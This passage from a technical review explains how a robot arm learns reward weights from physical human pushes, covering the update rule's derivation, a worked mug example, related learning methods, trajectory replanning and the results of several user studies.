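The integral runs over every path the person might have intended. The robot cannot treat it as a constant, because its value depends on θ, and it cannot compute it either. Both papers use a Laplace approximation, which expands the exponent to second order around ξ_R and so turns the integral into a Gaussian one. At ξ_R itself the distance penalty is zero and the exponent equals θ·Φ(ξ_R), so the leading factor of the result is exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)). The Gaussian formula has other factors, which depend on the slope and curvature of the reward at ξ_R, but both papers leave them out, at some cost in accuracy. With Z(θ) replaced by the leading factor, the observation model becomes:

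P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

An integral over all possible paths has turned into a comparison with one path, the robot's current plan.

The robot also needs a prior, which describes what it believes before anyone pushes. The papers use a Gaussian centred on the initial weights θ̂⁰, with variance α for every weight:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α)

Suppose pushes arrive at time steps 0 to t, and write ΔΦ^τ for the difference in feature counts at step τ. If the pushes are independent of one another once θ is given, the probability of θ after all of them is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each push. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the MAP estimate is the θ that makes this sum largest:

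L(θ) = Σ (θ·ΔΦ^τ − λ‖ξ_H^τ − ξ_R^τ‖²) − (1/2α)‖θ − θ̂⁰‖²

The effort terms do not contain θ, so they subtract the same amount from every candidate's score and cannot affect which candidate has the highest score. The designer therefore never has to choose a value for λ. A person who pushes harder still teaches the robot more, but only because the harder push changes the path more.

At the maximum, the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero:

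Σ ΔΦ^τ − (1/α)(θ − θ̂⁰) = 0

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives the estimate after the push at step t:

θ̂^(t+1) = θ̂⁰ + α Σ ΔΦ^τ

L is a linear function minus a quadratic one, so it has no other maximum. Every term of the sum except the newest is already part of the previous estimate θ̂^t. The robot can therefore forget the earlier pushes and add only the latest difference:

θ̂^(t+1) = θ̂^t + α(Φ(ξ_H^t) − Φ(ξ_R^t))

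#### Why the variance of the prior is the step size

Without the prior, L would be linear in θ and would have no maximum, because doubling any weights that explained a push well would double L. The prior penalizes moving away from θ̂⁰, and α controls the strength of the penalty. A large α means the initial weights were only a rough guess, so the estimate can move a long way on little evidence, while a small α keeps it close to θ̂⁰.

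Losey and colleagues also describe the rule as online gradient descent. The gradient of one push's log-probability is ΔΦ, and the robot takes a step along it with step size α. Designers often reduce the step size as data accumulate, but nothing in this derivation makes α shrink. Multiplying a Gaussian prior by a likelihood whose exponent is linear in θ moves the Gaussian's mean but leaves its variance unchanged. In this approximation, the robot is therefore as uncertain after a hundred pushes as before the first, and the hundredth push counts as much as the first.

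In practice, α has to represent both uncertainty about the initial weights and how reliably people push towards higher reward, because the observation model has no rationality coefficient β to represent that reliability. Multiplying the reward by β would change the step from αΔΦ to αβΔΦ, so a designer who thinks people push carelessly can get the same effect by lowering α.

How much the robot learns from a push also depends on the loop's speed. A single push lasts for many time steps, and the derivation treats each step as independent evidence. If the loop runs 100 times a second, a half-second push counts as 50 observations, even though the person made one decision. Running the loop twice as fast would roughly double the amount learned from the same push unless the designer also halved α. Li and colleagues later extended the method to corrections that depend on one another.

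### The mug's new weight

In the mug example, the feature is closeness to the table. At each waypoint it equals 1 − h/0.5, where h is the mug's height above the table in metres, so it is 0 half a metre up and 1 on the table. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness, so its plan initially depends only on path length, whose weight stays fixed.

The push at waypoint 2 lowers the five free waypoints by the amounts already found for the velocity norm. Each centimetre adds 0.02 to closeness.

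| | Waypoint 1 | Waypoint 2 (pushed) | Waypoint 3 | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered by (cm) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Gain in closeness | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The starting heights make no difference because the feature is linear in height. With α = 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24.

Maximizing the score L gives the same answer. Without the effort term, L(θ) = 0.48θ − θ². This rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 0.0576 at θ = 0.24, then falls back to 0 at θ = 0.48. Beyond 0.24, the penalty for moving away from the initial weight grows faster than the gain from explaining the push.

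The weight of 0.24 depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the person. For the same movement at waypoint 2, the acceleration norm would give a weight of 0.32. Under the velocity norm, the same force would give 0.27 if the person applied it at waypoint 3 and 0.15 at waypoint 5.

With several features, the rule changes the weight of every feature whose count has changed. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning. If the push also tilted the mug enough to reduce an uprightness count by 0.1, the weight on uprightness would fall by 0.05, whether or not the person meant to tilt it.

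### The same arithmetic in coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems that propose something and get back a slightly better version, though not necessarily the best one. If a search engine lists results A, B, C and D and someone clicks on B and D, they would presumably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. The paper's learning rule, the preference perceptron, adds the features of the improved result to the weights and subtracts the features of the proposed one. When α equals 1, the robot's update is the same rule applied to paths instead of search results.

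The preference perceptron needs no prior and no probability model. It mainly assumes that the user's version tends to be an improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with records of 16 students using Google. The ranking rebuilt from a student's clicks was better than Google's original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks left the ranking unchanged. Losey and colleagues make the equivalent assumption, that the intended trajectory has a higher reward than the planned one. This assumption is riskier for a push than for a click, because a click picks out a result directly, while the deformed path also depends on μ and on the norm.

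*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the perceptron's update another way, as the gradient of a convex loss function. Because different starting points lead to the same formula, good results from the formula cannot confirm that people have hidden weights and push the robot approximately rationally.

The perceptron can use a fixed step of 1 because its weights all start at zero. Changing the step size would only multiply every weight by the same number, which leaves the best-scoring result the same. The arm's weight on path length is fixed and nonzero, so α determines how many pushes it takes before closeness to the table outweighs a short path.

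Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the perceptron to robot arms. They trained two robots, PR2 and Baxter, on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, such as moving a knife past a person or an egg carton along a counter. A user could pick a better path from a ranked list on a touch screen or move one bad waypoint. On Baxter, holding the wrist made the arm feel weightless, so the user could move the waypoint by hand.

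Moving a single waypoint gives a much smaller update than a push that the robot spreads along the path. If the person moved only waypoint 2 of the mug's path down by 8 centimetres, closeness would rise by 0.16 and its weight by 0.08, a third of the change in the example.

Jain and colleagues also used features that are not sums over waypoints, including the object's greatest tilt in each third of the path and the frequencies at which it moved up and down. The update still works for these features because it only needs a list of feature values for each of the two paths, but the derivation from single-step rewards does not cover them.

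### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to choose routes like those an expert would draw on a map. Their method searches for weights under which the expert's route beats every alternative by a margin, which is larger for routes that differ more from the expert's. At each step, the planner finds the route that scores best under the current weights plus a bonus for differing from the expert's. The weights then move by the difference in feature counts between the expert's route and the planner's, and also shrink slightly towards zero.

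Without the bonus, the planner returns its current best route. If the weights also stop shrinking and ξ_H replaces the expert's route, the step is the same as the robot's update. The 2006 paper also suggests shrinking the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, which has the same purpose as the Gaussian around θ̂⁰. It describes an online version too, in which a robot plans a path and then receives either the correct path or corrections to its own.

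In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) trained both kinds of rule to read handwritten words. The rule with the margin bonus made noticeably fewer errors on new words than the perceptron rule, which quickly overfitted its 600 training examples.

Jain and colleagues found the opposite with corrections to robot paths. Their version of maximum margin planning treated each correction as the best possible path and retrained on all the corrections so far after every round. It ranked paths much less well than the perceptron, even though they gave it an unfair advantage by setting one of its parameters with hindsight. They blame the contradictory examples that build up when users' corrections are only improvements but the learner treats them as optimal.

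The two results are compatible. The training labels in the handwriting test were correct, so it made sense to require them to score higher than every alternative by a margin. A pushed path is only better than the robot's plan, not necessarily better than every other path, so learning from pushes is more like the perceptron.

| Method | Path compared with the plan | When the weights change | Step size |
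|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron on robot arms (Jain and colleagues) | A better path that the user selects or edits | After each proposed path | 1 |
| Online maximum margin planning (Ratliff and colleagues) | The correct path, taken as the best | After each planning problem | Smaller at each round |
| Learning from pushes (Bajcsy and colleagues) | A path inferred from a force | At every time step of a push | Constant, α |

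Timing is the main practical difference. Jain and colleagues' users looked at proposed paths in a simulator and gave feedback before the robot carried them out, so a slow planner only kept them waiting. Slow planning is a bigger problem for an arm that learns from pushes, because the arm is already moving when it gets the feedback.

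## How does the robot replan while it is moving?

Once a push has changed the weights, the path the arm is following is no longer the best one under them. The robot has to solve

ξ_R = arg max θ̂·Φ(ξ)

over all paths ξ, then move the arm onto the answer. Bajcsy and colleagues used a trajectory optimiser for the first job and a spring-and-damper law for the second. Several weaknesses of the method come from planning a single path instead of the best torque for every position the arm might be in.

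### The optimiser

The optimiser is TrajOpt, which Schulman, Duan and colleagues (2014) describe in *Motion planning with sequential convex optimization and convex collision checking*. It represents a path as a list of numbers, 700 of them for an arm with seven joints and 100 waypoints. It searches for the path with the lowest cost that stays within joint limits and avoids collisions. With −θ̂·Φ(ξ) as the cost, this is a search for the path with the highest reward.

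The true cost can have many local minima, so TrajOpt builds a convex approximation of it around the current path, whose single minimum a solver can find quickly. The approximation is reliable only near that path, so a trust region limits how far the path may move in one step. If the real improvement falls too far short of the predicted one, TrajOpt shrinks the region and tries again. Otherwise it takes the step and enlarges the region. It penalizes violated constraints and raises the penalties until the violations disappear, so the search can start from a straight line through an obstacle.

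Schulman and colleagues report that solving arm-planning problems took about 100 to 200 milliseconds on a 3.5 GHz Intel i7 processor. For an industrial arm lifting boxes off a stack, planning each motion typically took 30 to 50 milliseconds.

As written, the learning algorithm replans at every time step, but neither Bajcsy and colleagues nor Losey and colleagues report how often their arm did so. At 150 milliseconds per plan, a robot could finish six or seven plans a second, so a control loop running 100 times a second would run about 15 times on each plan. A 150-millisecond wait is short for a task that takes 15 seconds, as in their first user study.

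### The mug's new path

In the mug example, the push raised the weight on closeness to the table from 0 to 0.24. Before it, the best path was the shortest one, with the mug's height falling in a straight line from start to goal. Lowering the five free waypoints by offsets d, in metres, makes the path longer and costs (k/2)dᵀAd. Here A is the velocity matrix used for the deformation, and k is the fixed weight on path length, set at 24. Each metre of lowering adds 2 to closeness, so the reward changes by:

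0.24 × 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) − 12dᵀAd

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives 24Ad = 0.48 at every waypoint. Dividing by 24 and converting to centimetres gives the same equations as for the deformation, except that the right-hand side is 2 at every waypoint instead of 6 at the pushed waypoint and 0 elsewhere.

| Lowered by (cm) | Waypoint 1 | Waypoint 2 (pushed) | Waypoint 3 | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 | Total |
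|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed path, ξ_H | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Replanned path, new ξ_R | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 35 |

The deformation fades with distance from the push, so it lowers the mug by 2 centimetres at waypoint 5. The replanned path lowers it by 5 centimetres there, because the new weight rewards lowering equally at every waypoint. Losey and colleagues show the same effect with a point robot that has to pass two obstacles. Pushing the robot away from the first obstacle moves the replanned path further from both.

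The deformed and replanned paths agree at waypoint 2 only because k is 24. If k were 48, every replanned offset would be half as large, and after the person let go, the arm would rise from 8 centimetres below the original path to 4 centimetres below it. Even with k at 24, replanning can undo part of a push. The same force at waypoint 5 would lower that waypoint by 5 centimetres in the deformed path, but the resulting weight of 0.15 would lower it by only 3.1 centimetres in the new plan. The person would then have to push again to get the height they wanted.

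### What the person's hand feels

The robot tracks the plan with this control law:

u_R = K_R(q_R − q) + B_R(q̇_R − q̇)

Here q is the list of joint angles, q_R is the list of angles the plan calls for at this moment, and the dots mark velocities. Bajcsy and colleagues reverse the terms in the first bracket, which would drive the arm away from its plan. Losey and colleagues give the correct version.

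K_R is the stiffness, the strength of the spring. If it is 200 newtons per metre at the hand, holding the mug 8 centimetres below the planned path takes 16 newtons, about the weight of 1.6 kilograms. B_R is the damping, which resists any difference between the arm's velocity and the planned one. If it is 40 newton-seconds per metre, moving the mug at 0.2 metres per second relative to the plan takes another 8 newtons. With too little damping, the arm would swing past the planned path when the person let go.

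A fuller version of the law also sets the inertia the person feels, but it requires the controller to cancel the arm's own dynamics first. The experiments used the simpler version.

Stiffness also affects how much the robot learns. The person has to push harder to hold a stiffer arm at the same distance from its plan, and the deformation is proportional to the push. Doubling the stiffness, even if only to improve tracking, would therefore double the weight change for the same displacement, unless the designer halved μ.

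### Replanning from the start or from the present position

Losey and colleagues have the robot replan the mug's whole path from start to goal every time, even though the mug may already be halfway along it. They considered replanning only from the arm's present position to the goal, which would save time. But if the plan always passed through that position, the spring would never stretch and the arm would never resist. They argue that without this resistance, people cannot easily tell what the robot intends to do, so they don't know whether it needs more correction.

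Suppose the person has pushed the mug 12 centimetres down at waypoint 2, and the weight on closeness is now 0.24. The two ways of replanning give different paths:

| Lowered by (cm) | Waypoint 2 | Waypoint 3 | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start to goal | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| From the present position | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

If the robot replans from start to goal, the mug is 4 centimetres below the planned path and the spring pulls it up with 8 newtons, so the person can feel that the robot would carry the mug higher. If the robot replans from its present position, the person feels no pull from the spring.

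From that pull, the person can learn only what the arm is doing now. In the earlier table, the deformed path and the replanned path are both 8 centimetres lower at waypoint 2, so the person feels the same force whether the arm has learned a preference or only bent its path. The person can't feel a difference until around waypoint 4. This may be part of the reason people in the first user study did not find the learning arm more predictable than an ordinary one.

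Start-to-goal replanning wastes computing time on waypoints the arm has already passed. A bigger problem is that the new plan can jump at the arm's present waypoint. If the whole 8-centimetre change at waypoint 2 happened at once, the spring force would instantly change by 16 newtons. Losey and O'Malley had kept the start of each deformation fixed to prevent this kind of jolt. Frequent replanning makes each jump smaller because a push then changes the weights in many small steps.

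The other drawback is that the arm does not follow the best path from its current position. Under the new weights, the best way to continue from 12 centimetres down is 12, 10 and 6. The start-to-goal robot instead pulls the mug up towards a path that would be best only if the arm had never been pushed.

Replanning from the robot's present position would also make it harder to judge whether the robot had learned from the correction. If the weight on closeness stayed at 0, a robot that replanned after being pushed down 12 centimetres would still lower its next three waypoints by 9, 6 and 3 centimetres, because the shortest path from there to the goal is a straight line. The new path would keep part of the correction even though the robot had learned nothing.

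### Model predictive control

With model predictive control (MPC), the robot replans from its current position at every step. The controller solves for the best motion over a short horizon, applies only the first action, and then solves again. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an MPC controller that learns from corrections while it runs. It learns the boundary of what the person considers safe, but keeps the task reward fixed.

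One method that learns a safety boundary from corrections uses an arm that switches to zero torque when someone touches it, so the person can move it by hand without spring resistance. The robot treats the change in its hand's position and orientation as the correction, but uses only the direction. Each correction rules out settings of the safety boundary under which that direction would have been a mistake. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) had already used directions to learn an objective without first constructing an intended trajectory. Ignoring the size of a correction avoids the dependence on stiffness, but also discards any information in how far the person moved the arm.

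In the user study, a Franka arm carrying a watering pot past a sink had to pour more than 50 grams of water into it. People taught the arm successfully in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections per successful trial, so they could evidently correct an arm that did not push back. Xie and colleagues did not test a version with a spring, so the study does not show whether resistance would have helped.

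Some more recent work learns an MPC objective without using physical corrections during the task. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) fits the objective to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, and the controller can then use the fitted function directly.

### How replanning can fail

TrajOpt stops when a further step would improve the path by less than a set tolerance, so a small weight change may not change the path. In the mug example, replanning after the full push raises the reward by 0.084. The gain grows with the square of the weight, so a tenth of the weight gives a hundredth of the gain. With a tolerance of 0.001, the plan would not change until the best path moved waypoint 3 by about a centimetre. This would matter little for the mug, but the optimiser can also get stuck on a path much worse than the best one.

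Suppose a vase stands between the cabinet and the table, and the mug can pass on either side. The right-hand route scores 0.3 less for path length, but its closeness count is 1.5 higher, so it becomes the better route once the weight on closeness passes 0.2. The example push raises the weight to 0.24, which moves the best path to the right of the vase even though the person only wanted the mug lower.

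If TrajOpt starts from the old path, it will probably stay on the left, because every small step to the right runs into the vase. *Learning from Experience in Manipulation* describes choosing the starting guess so that a local optimiser begins in a better "basin of attraction", the region from which it reaches a particular solution. Schulman (2013) noted when he released the software that trying several starting paths makes the search more reliable. For an arm in motion, it also makes a sudden change of side more likely. *Multimodal Trajectory Optimization for Motion Planning* (Osa, 2020) lists returning only one solution as a common drawback of motion planners. A robot that kept both routes could stay on its current side unless the other was much better.

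Switching to the other side of the vase is dangerous when the robot replans from start to goal. The new path may pass safely to the right of the vase while the arm is still on the left. The control law has no term for obstacles, so the spring pulls the arm towards the new path even if the vase is in the way. TrajOpt has checked the new path for collisions, but not the arm's route to it. A plan that started from the arm's current position would include that route.

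One participant in the first study said that after a hard push the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". The papers do not identify the cause. The participant could have felt a change of route or a plan that arrived late, but the large change in reward weights from a hard push might be enough to explain it.

A delay in replanning can make the robot learn too much from a correction. Suppose the weight rises steadily to 0.24 over a half-second push, while the plan lags 150 milliseconds behind. If the person lets go as soon as the plan is low enough, the weight is already 0.07 higher than the one used for that plan. The arm then sinks nearly 3 centimetres further at waypoint 3 after the person has let go.

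In Xie and colleagues' simulation games, each learning update took about 0.15 seconds, and the game paused while it ran. On the real arm, they ran learning and control as separate processes, so the controller never had to wait for an update. Even so, they suggest that some trials may have failed partly because of a delay between the recorded correction and the robot's state.

Faster planning would not help with preferences about timing, because the planned point keeps moving while someone holds the arm back. If the point moves at 10 centimetres per second, it is 20 centimetres ahead of the arm after two seconds. With the stiffness used above, the spring then pulls with 40 newtons, so the arm speeds up when the person lets go, even though the person wanted it to wait.

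Both papers suggest that handling such preferences may require returning from trajectories to policies, which choose an action from the current state at every step. A policy could hold the mug still until the person's hand was out of the way, however long that took. MPC has some of this flexibility because it chooses each action from the arm's actual state and doesn't have to catch up with an old schedule. It would still need the position of the person's hand in its state, and a reward or constraint that made waiting worthwhile.

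## What happened when people tried it?

Two user studies tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. In both, the arm's reward function had the wrong weights, and participants pushed the moving arm as it carried a cup.

### Learning against ordinary impedance control

In the first study, Bajcsy and colleagues tested whether people do less work when the arm learns from their pushes. They recruited ten people aged 18 to 34 from the University of California, Berkeley, all of whom had technical backgrounds but had never used this arm. Each person worked with two versions of the arm, one that ran the full learning loop and one that used the same impedance control without changing its weights. The experimenters varied which version came first.

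After a practice task, participants did three tasks. In the first, the arm let the cup tilt, and they had to keep it upright. In the second, it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third, it carried it over a laptop. Each motion lasted 15 seconds, and each person did every task twice with each version, for 120 motions in all. The reward had two features, path length and one specific to the task, and the arm had to learn only the weight of the second.

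An experimenter cannot directly observe a person's true weights, so Bajcsy and colleagues chose the correct weight themselves. Before each task, they showed the participant the arm's original path and the ideal one, and asked them to get the arm to follow the ideal path with as little pushing as possible. They measured the total force, the time people spent pushing, and the task cost, which is how far the relevant feature ended up from its value on the ideal path.

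Learning reduced force, interaction time and task cost, with p < 0.0001 for each. The F statistic, which would be around 1 if the two versions did equally well, was 86.29 for force, 75.52 for interaction time and 21.85 for task cost. These values imply that the choice of version accounted for about 43% of the variation in force, 39% in time and 16% in cost. The smaller effect on cost makes sense, because even without learning, a person can keep the arm near the ideal path by holding it there for the whole motion.

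The p-values are probably too small. The F statistics have 1 and 116 degrees of freedom, and 116 is the number of motions minus four. This suggests that the analysis treated each motion as independent evidence, although each person contributed twelve. The survey doesn't have this problem, because it compares one set of answers per person for each version. Its differences were also large.

| Survey scale or question | Impedance only | Learning | F(1,9) | p |
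|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | 118.56 | < 0.0001 |
| It needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 | 85.25 | < 0.0001 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | 55.86 | < 0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Its response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

*Average ratings on a seven-point scale. Higher is better in every row.*

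Part of the gap in the understanding ratings shows only that people could tell the two versions apart, because one statement on that scale was "The robot learned from my corrections", which was false of the impedance arm. The effort rating is more useful because it agrees with the measured force.

People did not find the learning arm more predictable than the impedance arm, although Bajcsy and colleagues had expected them to. One participant said the learning arm "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about", but the participant who felt it "fall into another mode" after a hard push evidently found the change hard to follow. People also did slightly better on their second attempt with the impedance arm but not with the learning arm. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that ordinary impedance control may be easier to get used to.

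The JACO2 participants had only the arm's motion and the pull of the spring to tell them what it had learned, but an arm could also display this. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot more efficiently and in less time when they had both a headset that displayed the robot's inferences and a haptic signal that prompted them to teach. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a similar test in which people corrected a robot as it assembled a chair. The robot learned the task with less error when a monitor, or a headset and wristband, conveyed its learning than when people had only its motion as feedback.

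### Updating every weight or only one

The arm in the first study had only one weight to learn, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. In the second study, Losey and colleagues gave it two weights to learn, one for the cup's height above the table and one for its angle, and kept path length as a third feature.

Researchers compared the full update with a rule based on the assumption that the person means to change only one feature at a time. At each time step, this rule updates only the weight of the feature whose count has changed most. If a push lowered the mug and also tilted it slightly, the weight on uprightness would stay the same. The person can still change several weights during a task, because the feature with the largest change can differ from step to step.

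Losey and colleagues first tried both rules in simulation. A point robot started with two weights at 0 and had to learn a weight of 0.5 for carrying a cup near the table and 0 for its distance from the person. When the simulated person's pushes were accurate, the two rules gave identical results. The researchers then added random errors to the pushes, with a bias that tended to pull the cup towards the person's body. The simulated person now had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the single-feature rule. The full update had given weight to the distance from the person, and later pushes had to undo that. Because the researchers chose the bias, the simulation shows how such errors affect learning but not how often real people make them.

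The second user study had twelve participants aged 18 to 30, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task, only the weight on height was wrong. In the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too, so the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks under both rules. The experimenters explained how each rule worked and said which one the arm was using, but did not tell participants how to push.

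| Single-feature rule compared with the full update | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the path planned with the final weights | Better | Better |
| Cup height on that path | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and interaction time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

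When two weights started out wrong, the single-feature rule produced better final weights (p < 0.0001). Losey and colleagues scored the final weights by multiplying each one by its correct value and adding the results. Doubling all the weights doubles this score, so weights that are too large can score higher. However, the paths planned with the final weights also lost less reward under the single-feature rule.

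When only one weight was wrong, the single-feature rule protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but left the cup further from the correct height (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the rule would have changed only the weight on angle and discarded the evidence about height.

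The two rules differed greatly in their number of wrong-way updates (F(1,81) = 44.91 for the angle weight and 22.02 for the height weight). This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the single-feature rule changes only one weight per step and so makes fewer updates of every kind, including wrong ones. The share of updates that went the wrong way would be a fairer measure. When both weights were wrong, their match with the correct weights dipped partway through the task under the full update, and people had to push again to repair it. This is better evidence that the full update learns from accidental changes.

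Participants also rated the single-feature rule as less likely to make changes they had to undo (p < 0.01) and better at updating what they had meant to change (p = 0.031). Knowing how each rule worked may have influenced these ratings. Participants did not feel more successful with the single-feature rule, and the arm moved about equally well overall under both rules. In this short task with twelve participants, accidental learning made the weights worse but did not measurably make people push harder or longer.

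The update also assumes that pushes are independent of one another, but a push that repairs the effect of an earlier one depends on it. In the remote and in-person experiments of *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, people conveyed their objective best when the robot treated their corrections as a sequence.

### What the two studies leave open

The two studies were small, with 22 participant slots in total, and nobody over 34 took part. Almost all the participants had technical backgrounds, which may have made it easier for them to think of a motion as a set of separate, adjustable properties. Samples in this field have often been small. The wrist-robot experiment on path deformation also had ten participants, and Mehta and Losey later recruited 15 people from a campus, with an average age of 25.

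Fixing the objective in advance let the researchers measure whether the arm had learned it, but it also made the arm's task easier. The ideal path was the best one for some weighting of the arm's own features, so the objective was always one the arm could learn. Participants had also seen that path before the arm moved. Someone at home would have to notice a problem, decide what they wanted instead and start pushing within a 15-second motion.

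The features were few and easy to understand. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic reward would have more, including some that would mean little to the person pushing the robot. The scoring in the first study was also narrow, because Bajcsy and colleagues counted only the feature that needed changing. If someone tilted the cup while lowering it, the tilt did not add to the task cost.

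Much of the appeal of learning a reward is that it should carry over to new tasks. A weight on height, for example, should also apply when the arm carries a cup from another shelf to another table. Both studies tested the learning only on the task in which it happened, and Bajcsy and colleagues list transfer to other tasks as an open question. The first study also didn't test a version that kept the deformed path without learning from it, so it cannot separate the benefit of learning a reward from the benefit of any lasting change to the plan.

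### When people choose to push

Participants in the JACO2 studies knew that the arm would start out wrong and how to correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to judge whether a robot needed correcting. Sixty people from a university community each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. For half the participants, the arm would have succeeded without help on 25% of attempts, and for the other half on 75%.

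The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some people saw short, efficient motions, which the paper calls predictable. Others saw legible motions, which exaggerate the direction of travel so an observer can guess the goal early. The rest saw illegible motions, which at first head towards the wrong goal. Each combination of competence and motion had ten people.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the more competent arm and so correct it later. The opposite happened.

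| | Arm that succeeds 25% of the time | Arm that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Motion left at first correction, legible | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Motion left at first correction, predictable | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the arm would fail, though with only ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

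People responded differently to the same kinds of error depending on how well the arm had performed before, which the model of the person behind the weight update doesn't account for. An arm that learns also improves over time, so people may start to push it for smaller errors, or when nothing is wrong. With a constant step size, an unnecessary push changes the weights as much as a necessary one that changes the features equally. A poorly performing arm most needs correcting, but it learns nothing from the failures people leave uncorrected.

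It is less clear whether a robot should treat the absence of a push as approval. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1% of the motions people did not correct would have failed with the competent arm, compared with 4.1% with the other, and they advise against reading too much into a lack of correction when a robot is competent. But the success rates and missed corrections in their table imply about 1% for the competent arm and 26% for the other, which would support the opposite advice.

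The study also offers some evidence that people weigh effort against results. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak. It was weaker when an incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved predictably. A robot therefore has little reason to assume that a hard push is accurate.

The arm in this study did not learn, although Wang and colleagues told participants that it was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. The researchers paid everyone the maximum and explained the deception afterwards. People who pushed a JACO2 arm, by contrast, could feel its behavior change, which might have affected when they pushed next. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their tests treated repeated corrections by one person as independent, a weakness that the first JACO2 study appears to share.

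In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed a larger set of these data, with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections. Many people waited until the arm had almost finished. When Wang later kept only corrections from the first 90% of a motion, 876 remained, so if both counts cover the same corrections, about three-quarters came in the last tenth. A robot that learns from a push that late can improve almost none of the current task. The task probably encouraged waiting, because the arm's mistake was where it put the shape down, whereas people can see early in a motion that a mug is too high.

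The 2026 analysis also tested what prompts people to step in. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted corrections better than one that used only how close the motion was to optimal, which is the factor Boltzmann models of corrections rely on. Removing that factor from the larger model made its predictions of later corrections worse, so the factor was still useful. But the researchers defined the optimal motion as the shortest path to the goal, so their result suggests only that path length doesn't fully explain why people push. A reward with more features might have predicted the corrections better.

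## Does the robot need a reward function, or is reshaping the path enough?

A robot could respond to a push by changing only its planned motion, without inferring why the person pushed. The first JACO2 study did not test this option, but several methods work this way. They differ mainly in how much of the motion one push can change.

### Keeping the deformed path

The simplest method makes the intended trajectory ξ_H the new plan, and the next push deforms that plan again. This method needs no features, weights or planner.

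Losey and colleagues used a simulation to compare reshaping the path alone with also learning a reward function. A point robot carried coffee in a straight line that crossed a laptop, and the simulated person wanted it to go around. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the path the person wanted, the person guided it back. One version of the robot only deformed its path after a correction, while the other used the same deformation rule and also updated its reward function. The learning robot followed the wanted path on its own after four corrections. The deforming robot's path ended up with a series of local bends, and the person had to correct it more often.

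The paper contradicts itself about effort. It says that the person "also expends more effort with Learning", but the caption of the figure this describes says that people work harder with the deforming robot, and the paper concludes from the simulation that learning takes less effort. The quoted sentence is probably a slip, since the learning robot needed fewer corrections of the same kind.

The simulation favoured the learning robot because it already had a feature for the laptop. In the mug example, which robot does better depends on what the person wants. If they want the mug lower along the whole path, by the amounts in the first row below, the learning robot makes that change after one push at waypoint 2. The deforming robot's path gradually returns towards the old one, so the person has to push again at every later waypoint.

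| Lowered by (cm) | Waypoint 2 | Waypoint 3 | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Plan after a push at waypoint 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan after another at waypoint 3 | passed | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Plan after another at waypoint 4 | passed | passed | 8 | 4 |
| Plan after another at waypoint 5 | passed | passed | passed | 5 |

The four pushes add up to nearly 80% more force than the single one.

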